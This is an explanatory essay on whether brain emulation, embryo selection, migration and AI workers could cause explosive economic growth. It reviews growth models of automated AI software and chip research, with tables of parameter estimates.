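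Ems would also have little choice about reinvestment. If an em's wage rose above the cost of running another one, employers would make more copies until it fell back. In a reply to readers, Hanson described the result as a subsistence economy that mostly makes computers, energy, cooling and buildings. Human owners could slow its growth by spending the profits on themselves instead of reinvesting them. Hanson's estimate for human-level AI in general was less extreme, with the economy doubling every few months or faster once such AI was as cheap to rent as a human worker (Hanson, in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*).

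### Clones

Reproductive cloning means putting the genes from an adult's cell into an egg and growing that egg into a baby. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep this way in 1996, after 277 attempts. In 2018 a team in Shanghai announced two healthy cloned monkeys, from 79 embryos placed in 21 surrogate mothers. Nobody has shown that they have cloned a human.

*What If Everyone Was A Clone?* describes human clones as "identical twins separated in time", so a clone of Jennifer Doudna would be born without her training in biology.

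The clone would probably also be less exceptional than the original. If genes explain half of the variation in a talent, a clone gets on average half of the original's advantage. If the original's level of talent is found in one person in 30,000, the average clone's would be found in about one in 44. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* suggests that large families of clones could make up some of the difference, because their schools could learn exactly how to teach one kind of child. Training might become better and cheaper, but it would still take many years.

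### Selecting embryos

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually have several embryos to choose from. Embryo selection means testing their genes and implanting the one with the best predicted result, which could be for health, height or intelligence. The average gain is

gain = i × s

where s is how much the predictions vary among a couple's embryos, and i is how far the best one stands above the average. It is 0.56 for the best of two embryos, 1.54 for the best of ten and 2.51 for the best of 100.

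Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2014 that the standard deviation of predicted IQ among a couple's embryos (s) could reach 7.5 points if scientists knew the effects of all the relevant genes.

| Method | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 10, for 5 generations | Up to 65 |
| Best of 10, for 10 generations | Up to 130 |

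Real genetic predictions are much less accurate. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing among ten embryos with the genetic predictors of the time would gain about 2.5 IQ points. In 2024 *The Guardian* reported that a start-up, Heliospect, was advertising gains of more than six points and charging up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos. Most couples can produce far fewer embryos than that.

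Suppose every couple's children gained the full 11.5 points. Studies of individual earnings suggest that each point raises pay by about 1%, so output per worker would eventually rise by about 12%. There would be no gain for the first twenty years, and the selected generation would then take another 45 years to replace the whole workforce. Over those 45 years, selection would add about a quarter of a percentage point a year to growth. If each point were worth five times as much, because cleverer people also help their colleagues, selection would add about 1.25 percentage points a year.

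The effect on research could be larger. An average gain of 11.5 points would give the world about nine times as many people with an IQ above 145. On the generous assumption that only these people make discoveries, and with a β of 3.1, the increase would eventually double the level of technology but would not permanently raise its growth rate.

The last two rows of the table describe proposals for repeated embryo selection in a laboratory. Scientists would take cells from the best embryo, turn them into eggs and sperm, make new embryos from these and select again. Each round might take months instead of decades. Japanese scientists have made working eggs from mouse skin cells. In 2025 a team in Oregon made human eggs from skin cells, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes.

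Even if the method worked in humans, the predictions might fail for gene combinations that no living person has. The children would also need to grow up, so if the first were born in 2040, they would start work around 2060.

### Why twenty years is so long

The growth formula for machines that take time to install also works for workers who take time to grow up. The table shows its results for a workforce in which nobody retires.

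| New workers each worker adds per year | Doubling time, no delay | Doubling time, 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 years | 16 years |
| 0.2 | 3.5 years | 12 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 6 years |
| 50 | 5 days | 2.6 years |

If children take twenty years to join the workforce, every worker would need to have about 50 children a year for the workforce to grow by 30% annually. Cloning with artificial wombs could remove the limit on births, but somebody would still have to raise the children.

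### Higher birth rates and migration

Higher birth rates could make the total economy grow somewhat faster, but they would at first make people poorer on average. For twenty years there would be more children to support but no additional workers. After that, the new workers would need their own machines and buildings.

In the long run, more people would mean more researchers. With β at 3.1, each additional percentage point of growth in the number of researchers adds about 0.3 points to the growth of technology. This growth effect would last as long as the population kept growing faster, but it is far too small to be explosive. Governments also don't know how to raise birth rates much. South Korea has spent more than $200 billion trying since 2006, but its fertility rate fell to 0.72 children per woman in 2023.

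Migration avoids the delay because migrants are often adults who can work almost at once. Workers produce far more in countries with better machines, firms and institutions, so migration can raise world output without adding people to the world. The economist Michael Clemens reviewed estimates of the effect of opening every country's borders and concluded that world output might rise by 50–150%. If open borders doubled output over thirty years, annual world growth would rise from 3% to about 5.4% during that time and then fall back.

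Most of that gain would go to the migrants, so growth per person would rise much more for the world than for the countries they moved to. Scientists who moved to better laboratories could also speed up research everywhere. But the estimates assume that hundreds of millions of people would move, and that rich countries would remain as productive after they arrived. Voters in those countries have shown little sign of allowing migration on that scale.

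### What could matter within decades

Migration could raise world output substantially within decades, and it requires a change of policy rather than new technology. Embryo selection and higher birth rates could raise output modestly in the second half of the century. None of the three could cause explosive growth, because the extra output would not quickly produce more workers.

Brain emulation could cause explosive economic growth only if scientists mapped a human brain, learned to infer how neurons behave from their structure, and ran the emulation for less than it earned. Robots would also have to do the physical work.

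Past progress is a poor guide to when anyone could map a human brain. The largest complete map grew from 302 neurons in 1986 to 166,700 in 2026, doubling about every four and a half years. At that pace, a human map would arrive around 2110. But the largest map in 2023 covered only 3,000 neurons, and at the pace since then, a human map would arrive around 2036. Meeting the earlier date would require both enormous spending and cheaper proofreading, and a map would be only the first step towards emulating a brain.

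Emulation within a few decades therefore probably depends on AI greatly speeding up neuroscience. AI that capable could also do much of the economy's other work without being a copy of a person.

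## AI that does ordinary work

AI is the closest real counterpart of the Duplicator. Training a large AI model is expensive, but a company has to do it only once and can then run as many copies as its chips and electricity allow. Every copy starts with everything the model has learned. An AI worker is a running copy that does tasks somebody would otherwise pay a person to do. The more an economy produces, the more chips and power stations it can build to run AI workers, so labour becomes an accumulable input again.

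In *Transformative AI*, a lecture at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) divides economic history by which input was scarce. Land was scarce in the farming age, and labour has been scarce in the industrial age. AI that can do what workers do would end the scarcity of labour.

The supply of AI workers can grow very quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, grew 4.6-fold in a year. Demand seems to be growing even faster, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But this growth doesn't show that the Duplicator's feedback loop has begun, because the rest of the economy pays for the chips and people still build the data centres.

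### How AI workers compare with copied people

| | Copied person | AI worker in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Ten years of one person's output per copy, in Karnofsky's example | About $11 an hour for a leading model, in the example below |
| Speed | Same as the original | Fast at writing, but about 40 minutes a task in one test of using a computer |
| Range of skills | Everything the original can do | 41% of the freelance projects in one test |
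| Learning on the job | Same as the original | Mostly through written notes |
| Physical work | Yes | Only with a robot |

The prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026, give a rough estimate of an AI worker's hourly cost. Anthropic charges $40 for every million tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model writes, and $0.20 for every million that it rereads. Suppose an AI worker writes 50 tokens a second without a break, and rereads 100,000 tokens of earlier work 200 times an hour. The writing costs $7.20 and the rereading $4, for a total of about $11 an hour. A person paid $60,000 a year costs about $30 an hour. However, if only 41% of the AI worker's attempts succeed, each success costs 2.4 times as much, and someone still has to check which attempts succeeded.

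How fast AI works depends on the task. Customers can run Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times faster by paying double for each token. Work that involves using ordinary software is slower. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task in a test of computer use, down from about 75 for an earlier model. A company can also divide work among many copies, and one copy of Fable 5.2 can direct more than a thousand others. This speeds up a search through thousands of documents, but not a job in which each step depends on the one before.

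The best evidence on the range of AI's skills comes from the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and web design. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, partly because the researchers had also improved the software the model worked with. In November 2026 Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

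That is an extraordinary rise for thirteen months, but it doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of all jobs. A freelance project has a clear brief and a finished product, whereas many jobs involve working out what needs doing, dealing with colleagues and taking responsibility for the result. When Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2 and five other models on its own staff's work in November 2026, none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

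A copied person would get better at a job by doing it, but companies usually finish training a model before they release it, so an AI worker has to keep what it learns on the job in written notes. Every copy can use the same notes, and rereading 500,000 tokens of them costs ten cents. But written notes leave out much of what a worker learns by doing a job. AI has an advantage over the Duplicator in that a company can replace every copy at once when it trains a better version of its model.

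AI workers fall furthest behind in physical work. Fable 5.2 scored 65% on a simulated test of robot control, up from 28% for the previous version, so the software is improving fast. But real robots also have to deal with worn parts and objects that slip, and most humanoid robots still can't do much useful work.

### Falling prices and rising wages

AI could become worth using for more jobs if it gets cheaper or if people get more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites another team's estimates of 24-fold and 3-fold a year for two mathematics tests. If costs fell 9-fold a year, an AI worker that started out costing a thousand times as much as a person would cost the same as a person after a little over three years.

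These figures measure the price of tasks that AI could already do. The price of using the best models has fallen much more slowly, because companies keep replacing them with more capable ones. For example, Fable 5.2 costs only 20% less per token than the previous version.

Even if machine workers never improved, rising wages would eventually make them worth buying, as Robin Hanson pointed out in 2001. Trammell and Korinek present this argument as a choice between two investments. People can buy ordinary equipment, which makes workers more productive, or machine workers, which replace them. At first the equipment pays better. As technology improves and each worker has more equipment, wages rise while the return on equipment stays about the same. Machine workers become the better investment once

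equipment per worker > price of a machine worker × α/(1 − α)

where α is capital's share of income. If α is a third, people start building machine workers when the equipment each human worker uses is worth half as much as one machine worker.

Suppose machine workers now cost ten times too much to meet this condition. If equipment per worker grows by 2% a year, they become worth building after about 116 years. If their price also halves every two and a half years, as the price of computing has recently done, the wait is less than nine years. The timing of automation therefore depends largely on how fast prices fall, although nobody has yet built a machine that can do every job, at any price.

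Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, report that in Hanson's calculations the economy grows by 4.3% a year before machine workers are widespread. Growth then rises to roughly the rate at which computing improves, which he put at 40% a year.

### Three ways AI could cause explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for Epoch AI and identified three mechanisms that could push growth above 30% a year.

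The first is the Duplicator's loop between output, workers and ideas. Using the findings of Bloom and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that growth accelerates if fixed resources earn less than about 32% of income, the same condition as for the Duplicator.

The second mechanism works even if technology never improves. AI workers could multiply so fast that output grows by 30% a year through numbers alone. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, this happens if the cost of adding one AI worker is no more than

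$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the fraction of output that people save and invest. An economy that saves 20% can reach 30% growth if an AI worker costs up to $15,000. One that saves 40% can afford to pay about $40,000.

One estimate of the cost of an AI worker is based on the assumption that AI software could be as efficient as the human brain, which may perform around 10^15 operations a second. At 2023 prices, that much computing power cost about $15,000. In Karnofsky's example, a copy costs as much as one person produces in ten years, or about $1.2 million for an average American worker. An AI worker would therefore be about 80 times cheaper than the copy in his example.

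That estimate is fragile. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, an AI worker would cost $150,000, and people would have to invest everything they produced. The estimate also leaves out robots, wear, and the rise in chip prices that a rush to buy chips would cause. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that a chip lasts three years. They calculate that if machines and chips wear out at about 30% a year, people would have to save 40% of output instead of 20%. Some East Asian countries have saved that much, but the world as a whole doesn't. On the other hand, computing has become cheaper since 2023, and AI could turn out to be more efficient than the brain.

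The third mechanism is a level effect large enough to look like explosive growth for a while. If AI does most tasks almost for free, and everyone who used to do them moves to the tasks that remain, output rises by a factor of

f^(−1/(1−σ))

where f is the fraction of tasks left to people and σ is how easily one task can replace another. With a tenth of tasks left and σ at 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. (The earlier figure of tenfold assumed that tasks could not replace each other at all.) A hundredfold rise is enough for 30% growth for over 17 years. If it took 80 years, it would add only about 6% a year.

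Erdil and Besiroglu consider this the weakest of the three arguments. The formula assumes unlimited AI labour, but they estimated that the world's computers in 2023 could have run at most 100 million AI workers, or about 3% of the human workforce. The world would first need far more chips. Still, the argument shows that explosive growth doesn't strictly require AI to do everything.

### Objections and odds

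Erdil and Besiroglu also assessed nine objections and gave each a rough probability of preventing explosive growth.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or other inputs cannot expand fast enough | 10–33% |
| Automation happens slowly | 10–33% |
| AI does not reliably do what people want | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
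| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | 1–10% |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | 1–10% |
| The laws of physics limit output | 1–10% |

They take regulation, scarce inputs and slow automation most seriously. They expect regulation to slow AI without stopping it, much as controls on nuclear weapons have slowed their spread, because AI would bring such large economic and military advantages. They use history to estimate the risk from scarce inputs. Growth has become about thirty times faster since the farming age, and one new obstacle, slow population growth, appeared along the way. From this they derive a 40% chance that another obstacle will appear before growth becomes ten times faster again. They then lower that figure because there seems to be enough land and energy for an economy a hundred times larger.

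Slow automation would delay explosive growth but might not prevent it. Suppose AI takes over 2.5% of all tasks each year, finishing in 40 years, with σ at 0.5 and unlimited AI labour. By the formula above, automation would add about 5% a year to output at first and 11% halfway through. Growth would pass 30% only in the last eight years, because the tasks not yet automated would limit total output. Decades of moderate growth would therefore be weak evidence against explosive growth later.

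Erdil and Besiroglu think that if AI can do most or all of the work people do, explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", which they define as a 33–66% chance. They consider any estimate below 20% unreasonably low. In their introduction, they also give about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen this century, a stronger claim that they don't argue for in the paper.

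Their odds depend on the objections being related. If each of the first five had a 20% chance of preventing explosive growth, each of the other four had a 5% chance, and all were independent, the chance that none of them would prevent it would be only 27%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the true chance is higher because the obstacles would tend to be overcome together. If millions of AI workers can get round one shortage, they can probably get round others. That is plausible for shortages of land or energy, but less so for regulation, since more capable AI might make governments more determined to restrict it.

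### Epoch AI's GATE model

GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, simulates how the world economy would change as AI became able to do more tasks. In the model, spending on AI pays for research, which lets AI do more kinds of work, and for chips, which let people run more copies of it.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks, and that it passes 30% a year when roughly 50–70% are automated. These results assume that displaced workers can move freely to other tasks and that tasks are somewhat poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.61.

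Potlogea and Ho made the model more cautious in three ways. They assumed that AI developers keep only part of the value of their research, that investors are unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do, and that displaced workers can't move to new tasks. With all three changes, growth was 12% when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it still became explosive at around full automation.

The model's short-term results are much less convincing. It predicted 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. It also implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output and fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had planned for their Stargate data centres. The reasoning is that workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so a technology that could do all their work would be worth an enormous investment.

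Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. But investors may have good reasons for caution that the model leaves out, such as the difficulty of building robots, the time companies take to adopt new technology, and the risk that competitors will capture the profits. GATE is therefore more useful for showing how growth depends on the extent of automation than for predicting when growth will speed up.

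### Three scenarios for the United States in 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper published by Anthropic's research institute, describes three scenarios for how much AI could change the US economy by 2030. The scenarios start from current measurements of AI use. The paper does not estimate how likely each one is.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
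|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can do or help with | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **Results at the start of 2030** | | | |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
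| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The percentages in the first five rows refer to work that people did before AI, weighted by pay. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of that work and slightly more than doubles productivity on it, which raises total factor productivity by 13%. This accounts for less than half of the rise in output. Most of the rest comes from extra capital, because AI work needs chips and data centres. The economy ends up with 56% more capital than it would have had otherwise.

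Even in the extreme scenario, growth reaches only 15%, half of the threshold for explosive growth. That is still more than three times the fastest growth of the dot-com boom, 4.7% in 1999. Office workers' wages in this scenario are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in manual and personal jobs are 34% higher because that work has become the scarce input.

Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected from AI, and put each person's answers into the model. The median result was an 8.6% rise in output by 2030, close to the substantial scenario. This result reflects public opinion and is poor evidence of which scenario will happen.

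Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that economists who read a draft disagreed about the range of scenarios. Some thought the extreme scenario was better described as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one already understated what the data show.

### Why the two models give different answers

On a comparable measure of automation, the models' growth rates differ by about a factor of two, which is less than the gap between their headline figures. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of the work people used to do and growth is 15%. GATE counts a task as automated once AI can do it, whether or not anyone uses AI for it. It gives growth of more than 20% at 30% automation, but the closer match to its definition is the share of tasks AI can do or help with, which is half in the extreme scenario. At that level GATE gives growth of nearly 30%, and the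 remaining difference has several causes.

One is how easily tasks can replace each other, measured by σ. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5, and GATE sets it at about 0.61. The table uses the formula for nearly free AI labour to show how much σ affects the eventual rise in output.

| Tasks automated | Rise in output, σ = 0.5 | Rise in output, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.0-fold | 2.5-fold |
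| 50% | 4-fold | 6-fold |
| 70% | 11-fold | 21-fold |

σ matters only moderately at first, but much more once AI does most of the work. Jones and Tonetti argue for a value well below either of these. In the extreme scenario, AI labour still costs a little under half as much as the human work it replaces. In GATE, AI labour can become much cheaper and more plentiful as people build more chips.

The models also differ in how fast capital can expand. In GATE, investors who see the value of automation can put a quarter of world output into AI almost immediately. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock rises by 3% for every 1% rise in the price of renting it. When they lowered the 3% to 1%, output in the extreme scenario rose by 21% instead of 32%. When they let capital expand without any rise in its rental price, output rose by 43%. They chose 3%, a fairly high figure, because companies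 can build data centres within a year or two and raise money for them around the world.

The scenarios also show lower growth because they stop at the start of 2030, when AI's abilities and use are still increasing. In the extreme scenario, growth is still rising then, so the model could produce more than 15% over a longer period. GATE, by contrast, continues until AI can do everything.

Korinek and colleagues stop in 2030 mainly because they leave out advances in robots. AI in their model can do only office and professional work, which employs 62% of American workers. GATE has no robots either, but it lets AI take over physical tasks as well, without counting the cost of the machines needed to do them. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios therefore probably understate growth if robots improve quickly, and GATE probably overstates it if they don't.

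Robots may matter less than this suggests for reaching 30% growth, but they matter a great deal for sustaining it. If AI did all office and professional work for almost nothing, the displaced workers moved into physical jobs, and everyone else kept working, output would rise about sevenfold once capital had caught up, assuming σ is 0.5. That is enough for 30% growth for seven years or 10% growth for twenty. Charles Jones's much smaller figure of 19% for automating all cognitive work leaves out what the displaced workers would produce in their new jobs. After the sevenfold rise, growth would again depend on the number of people available for physical work, unless robots could do that too.

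AI that speeds up research plays little part in either model. GATE includes research on AI itself but not general improvements in technology. In the scenarios, research receives a roughly fixed share of a larger economy, and even in the extreme case this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of this effect is probably a lower bound, because better ideas do not lead to better AI in their model.

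## AI that does research

AI workers can also do research, including research that improves AI. If an AI company uses AI to write more efficient AI software or design better chips, the same budget buys more AI labour, some of which can go back into research. A drug company that uses AI to find a better medicine also benefits people, but it doesn't get more researchers as a result.

### When software improves itself

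Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it can do with a given amount of computing power. With a fixed team of people doing the research, the usual research equation becomes

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

where dS/dt is how fast S is rising and β is the strength of diminishing returns. (Measuring time in suitable units removes the constant.) Dividing by S gives a growth rate of S^(−β). If β is above zero, growth slows as the software improves. Growth explodes only if β is below zero, which would mean that each advance made the next one easier to find. Bloom and colleagues found the opposite everywhere they looked.

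The result changes if AI does all the research. Doubling the efficiency of the software then doubles the number of researchers that the same chips can run, so the right-hand side gains an extra S:

dS/dt = S × S^(1−β) = S^(2−β)

The growth rate is now S^(1−β), which rises as long as β is below 1. Growth can keep accelerating even as ideas get harder to find, provided that the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

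The table assumes that software efficiency initially grows at a rate that would double it in a year. This is roughly the recent pace, according to research that Trammell and Korinek cite.

| β for software | First doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 months | 2 weeks |
| 0.8 | 11 months | 3 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.25 | 13 months | 5 years |
| 2 | 17 months | 740 years |

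With β at 0.5, all the doublings together take less than three years, however many there are. Mathematicians call the end point a singularity because S would become infinite there. Nobody expects that to happen, because software would approach some physical limit long before then and its growth would slow, but it could improve enormously first.

### Four loops together

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* combines the software loop with three others. Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive, which in their paper means that it keeps accelerating, when

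fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does: fY in producing goods and services, fS in software research, fH in chip research and fA in all other research. Each β measures how strongly returns diminish in one kind of research, and 1 − α is the labour share.

To see where the condition comes from, suppose AI labour rises by 1%. Software research effort then rises by fS%, which eventually makes software fS/βS% better. Chips improve by fH/βH% for the same reason. Output rises by fY% because AI does part of the work of producing it, and by a further fA/((1−α)βA)% because general technology improves. People can spend the extra output on more chips. Better software, better chips and more chips all add to the supply of AI labour. If they add more than 1% in total, each round produces a bigger increase than the last.

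Davidson and colleagues use 1 for βS, 0.2 for βH, 3.1 for βA and about 0.6 for the labour share.

| Where AI works | Contribution if AI did every task |
|---|---|
| Producing goods and services | 1.0 |
| Software research | 1.0 |
| Chip research | 5.0 |
| Other research | 0.5 |
| All four | 7.5 |

Since the total could reach 7.5, AI needs to do only 13% of the tasks in all four areas to bring it to 1. If AI works only on software and chip research, it has to do 17% of the tasks there, and if it works only on chip research, 20%. Software research alone reaches exactly 1 when AI does all of it, so progress continues at a steady rate. Fully automated production also reaches exactly 1 by itself, which is why an economy of self-copying machines grows steadily if the machines never improve.

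In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assumed that AI does all software research and 5% of tasks everywhere else. The simulation reached a singularity within six years. The 5% matters a lot because it raises the total from 1 to 1.33, mostly through chip research.

### Passing the threshold

Just above the 13% threshold, growth accelerates very slowly. Suppose AI does a quarter of chip research and nothing else, and chip efficiency initially doubles every two years. Ten doublings would take 17 years, and progress would then be only 41% faster than at the start. If AI did all chip research, the same ten doublings would take less than four years.

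AI labour could also explode while output grew much less. With AI doing 5% of production and 5% of general research, as in the simulation, a million times as much AI labour would raise output less than threefold, even after businesses had built all the extra machines worth building. If AI did half the tasks in both areas, the same increase would raise output about 40,000-fold. AI that could do all software research would probably be doing far more than 5% of other office work too. But a singularity in the equations doesn't guarantee 30% growth of world output, which depends heavily on how much ordinary work AI can do.

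### How hard is it to improve software and chips?

The borderline result for software holds only if β is exactly 1, and nobody knows β that precisely. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) collects estimates of 1/β, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles.

| Evidence | Doublings of efficiency | Implied β |
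|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Chess programs | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Problem-solving programs | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Davidson and Houlden's overall estimate | 1.2 (range 0.4–3.6) | 0.8 (0.3–2.5) |
| Eth and Davidson's range | 0.5–2 | 0.5–2 |

Their central estimate is on the accelerating side of 1, but the ranges extend well above and below 1. The overall estimate also relies partly on judgement. Davidson and Houlden raised it because better software gives AI new abilities as well as lowering its costs, and lowered it because research needs computing power for experiments. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance of software progress accelerating by itself at about 50%, which seems about as much as the evidence can support.

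For chips, the figure of 0.2 comes from Moore's Law. Chip efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the number of people working to improve it. Trammell and Korinek point out that this implies a β of 0.2 only if the chip industry has not benefited from ideas developed elsewhere. Chipmaking relies on advances in optics, chemistry and materials, so the industry probably has benefited, and the true β is probably higher.

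Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill adjust β several times. If people's thinking accounts for 60% of the inputs to chip research and equipment for the rest, β rises to about 0.33. Better chips also allow companies to train more capable models, which might halve it. They then raise it to about 0.25 because the easiest improvements have already been made, and note that experts think today's chip designs are approaching physical limits. They still expect β to be comfortably below 1, and give chip research about a 65% chance of accelerating by itself.

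The table shows how much these uncertainties change the amount of automation needed. The first row is Davidson and colleagues' result, and the other rows use the same condition with different values.

| Assumption | AI works in all four areas | Software and chip research only | Chip research only | Software research only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| βS = 1, βH = 0.2 | 13% | 17% | 20% | 100% (borderline) |
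| Software easier (βS = 0.5) | 12% | 14% | 20% | 50% |
| Software harder (βS = 2) | 14% | 18% | 20% | Never enough |
| Chips harder (βH = 0.33) | 18% | 25% | 33% | 100% (borderline) |
| Chips much harder (βH = 1) | 28% | 50% | 100% (borderline) | 100% (borderline) |

The uncertainty about how hard software is to improve hardly affects the combined threshold, although it matters for whether software could accelerate alone. The figure for chips affects the threshold more, but even if chips were as hard to improve as software, AI doing somewhat more than a quarter of the tasks in every area would be enough for acceleration.

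Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance of acceleration at about 75% if AI fully automates both software and chip research, and 90% if robots also build the chips. These odds leave out regulation and other efforts to slow AI down. They call their work a rough research note.

### Experiments, delays and weak links

AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Suppose progress depends equally on research labour and on computing power for experiments, and the number of chips stays the same. Doubling research labour then raises total research effort by only 41%, and software progress could accelerate on its own only if β were below 0.5. More efficient software might reduce the computing power each experiment needs, which would offset part of the problem. The shortage would limit the combined loops less, because better chips and higher output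 also supply computing power for experiments.

Another limit is how long each round of improvement takes. A company has to train and test a new model before that model can help build its successor. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the generation time and argues that it makes a singularity harder to reach than the economists' equations imply. If each generation took three months, software could improve tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold, and its level would still be finite after any number of years. A singularity requires the generations to get shorter and shorter. If the first took six months and each took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into a year.

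Ord also shows that the usual equations leave out an intermediate possibility. When dS/dt is S^(2−β), growth either is at most exponential or ends in a singularity. But if dS/dt were S × log S, the growth rate would keep rising forever without a singularity.

This is a good reason to distrust the date in the six-year simulation, but a much weaker reason to doubt explosive growth. AI labour that doubled every three months would never reach a singularity, but would still grow 16-fold every year. Ord adds that such models measure how cheaply AI can do research, not how intelligent it is, so in that respect they could understate what happens.

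Some research tasks may also be essential and hard to automate. Suppose AI does half of the tasks in a field of research and gets a hundred times cheaper, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks of 0.5. Its share of research spending falls from 50% to 9%, because most of the money goes to the tasks that people still do. The explosion condition depends on that share, so AI's success at some tasks can take the field back below the threshold. But if AI took over 95% of the tasks while it was getting cheaper, its share would rise to 66%. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Whether it would spread that fast depends on AI's abilities, which their model takes as given.

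Research on the physical world will take longer to speed up. Anthropic gives the example, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, that even AI able to design its successors could not quickly learn what a drug does over decades of use. This makes little difference to the explosion condition, since leaving out general research altogether raises the combined threshold only from 13% to 14%. Slow experiments would delay better medicines and materials much more than they would delay better AI.

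### Why automating research alone may not be enough

Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines do all the research but people still produce the goods. Better technology raises output, and higher output pays for more machine researchers. But steady progress requires research effort to grow about three times as fast as technology, and this feedback alone makes it grow only about as fast as technology. So without population growth, technological progress eventually slows down. If the population grows by 1% a year, automating research raises the long-run growth of technology from about 0.33% a year to 0.5%.

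The explosion condition leads to the same conclusion for general research, which contributes only 0.5 even when AI does all of it. The disagreement is therefore about chips and software, where returns diminish much more slowly, and about whether AI would also change the returns to other research.

Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that β would be about 1.7 if average ability had not fallen as more people became researchers. Companies running AI could avoid that fall by copying their best model. A β of 1.7 would double the contribution of general research to about 1, the borderline. Large AI systems might also work together better than separate people, and might combine more ideas at once than a human brain can hold.

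Automated research could cause a large temporary acceleration even if it doesn't cause a permanent one. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The stock of those chips has been doubling every ten months. Five more years at that pace would be enough to run 640 million virtual researchers.

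How much that would help depends on how much so many researchers would duplicate each other's work. Suppose technology now improves by 1% a year and research effort rises 65-fold. Technology would double in about four years if progress became 65 times as fast, but in about 15 years if it became only eight times as fast. Both cases fit the data on past research, which mainly show the ratio of β to λ (the return to more researchers).

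In the worst case that Trammell and Korinek describe, experiments have to be done one after another, so the growth rate has a maximum that adding researchers cannot raise. Research might also depend on information that people gain only by making and using products. AI developers have already used the vast amount of text on the internet, and further progress may require records of what workers learn on the job. In that case, research could not get far ahead of the rest of the economy.

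Profits could be a constraint too. If an invention costs $10 million to develop and earns $5 million a year, it has to stay ahead of its rivals for two years to pay for itself. A company that expects a better product to replace it in six months won't invest. This is less of an obstacle if AI makes inventions much cheaper to develop, or if governments pay for the research.

Trammell and Korinek still expect automated research to bring forward the automation of production, because AI systems doing research could work on better robots. A temporary acceleration in growth could then become permanent.

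### Why the 2030 scenarios show so little effect

In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, faster research adds almost nothing to growth because AI raises research effort only in proportion to GDP. If AI makes GDP 5% higher, total factor productivity growth rises from 1% a year to at most 1.05%.

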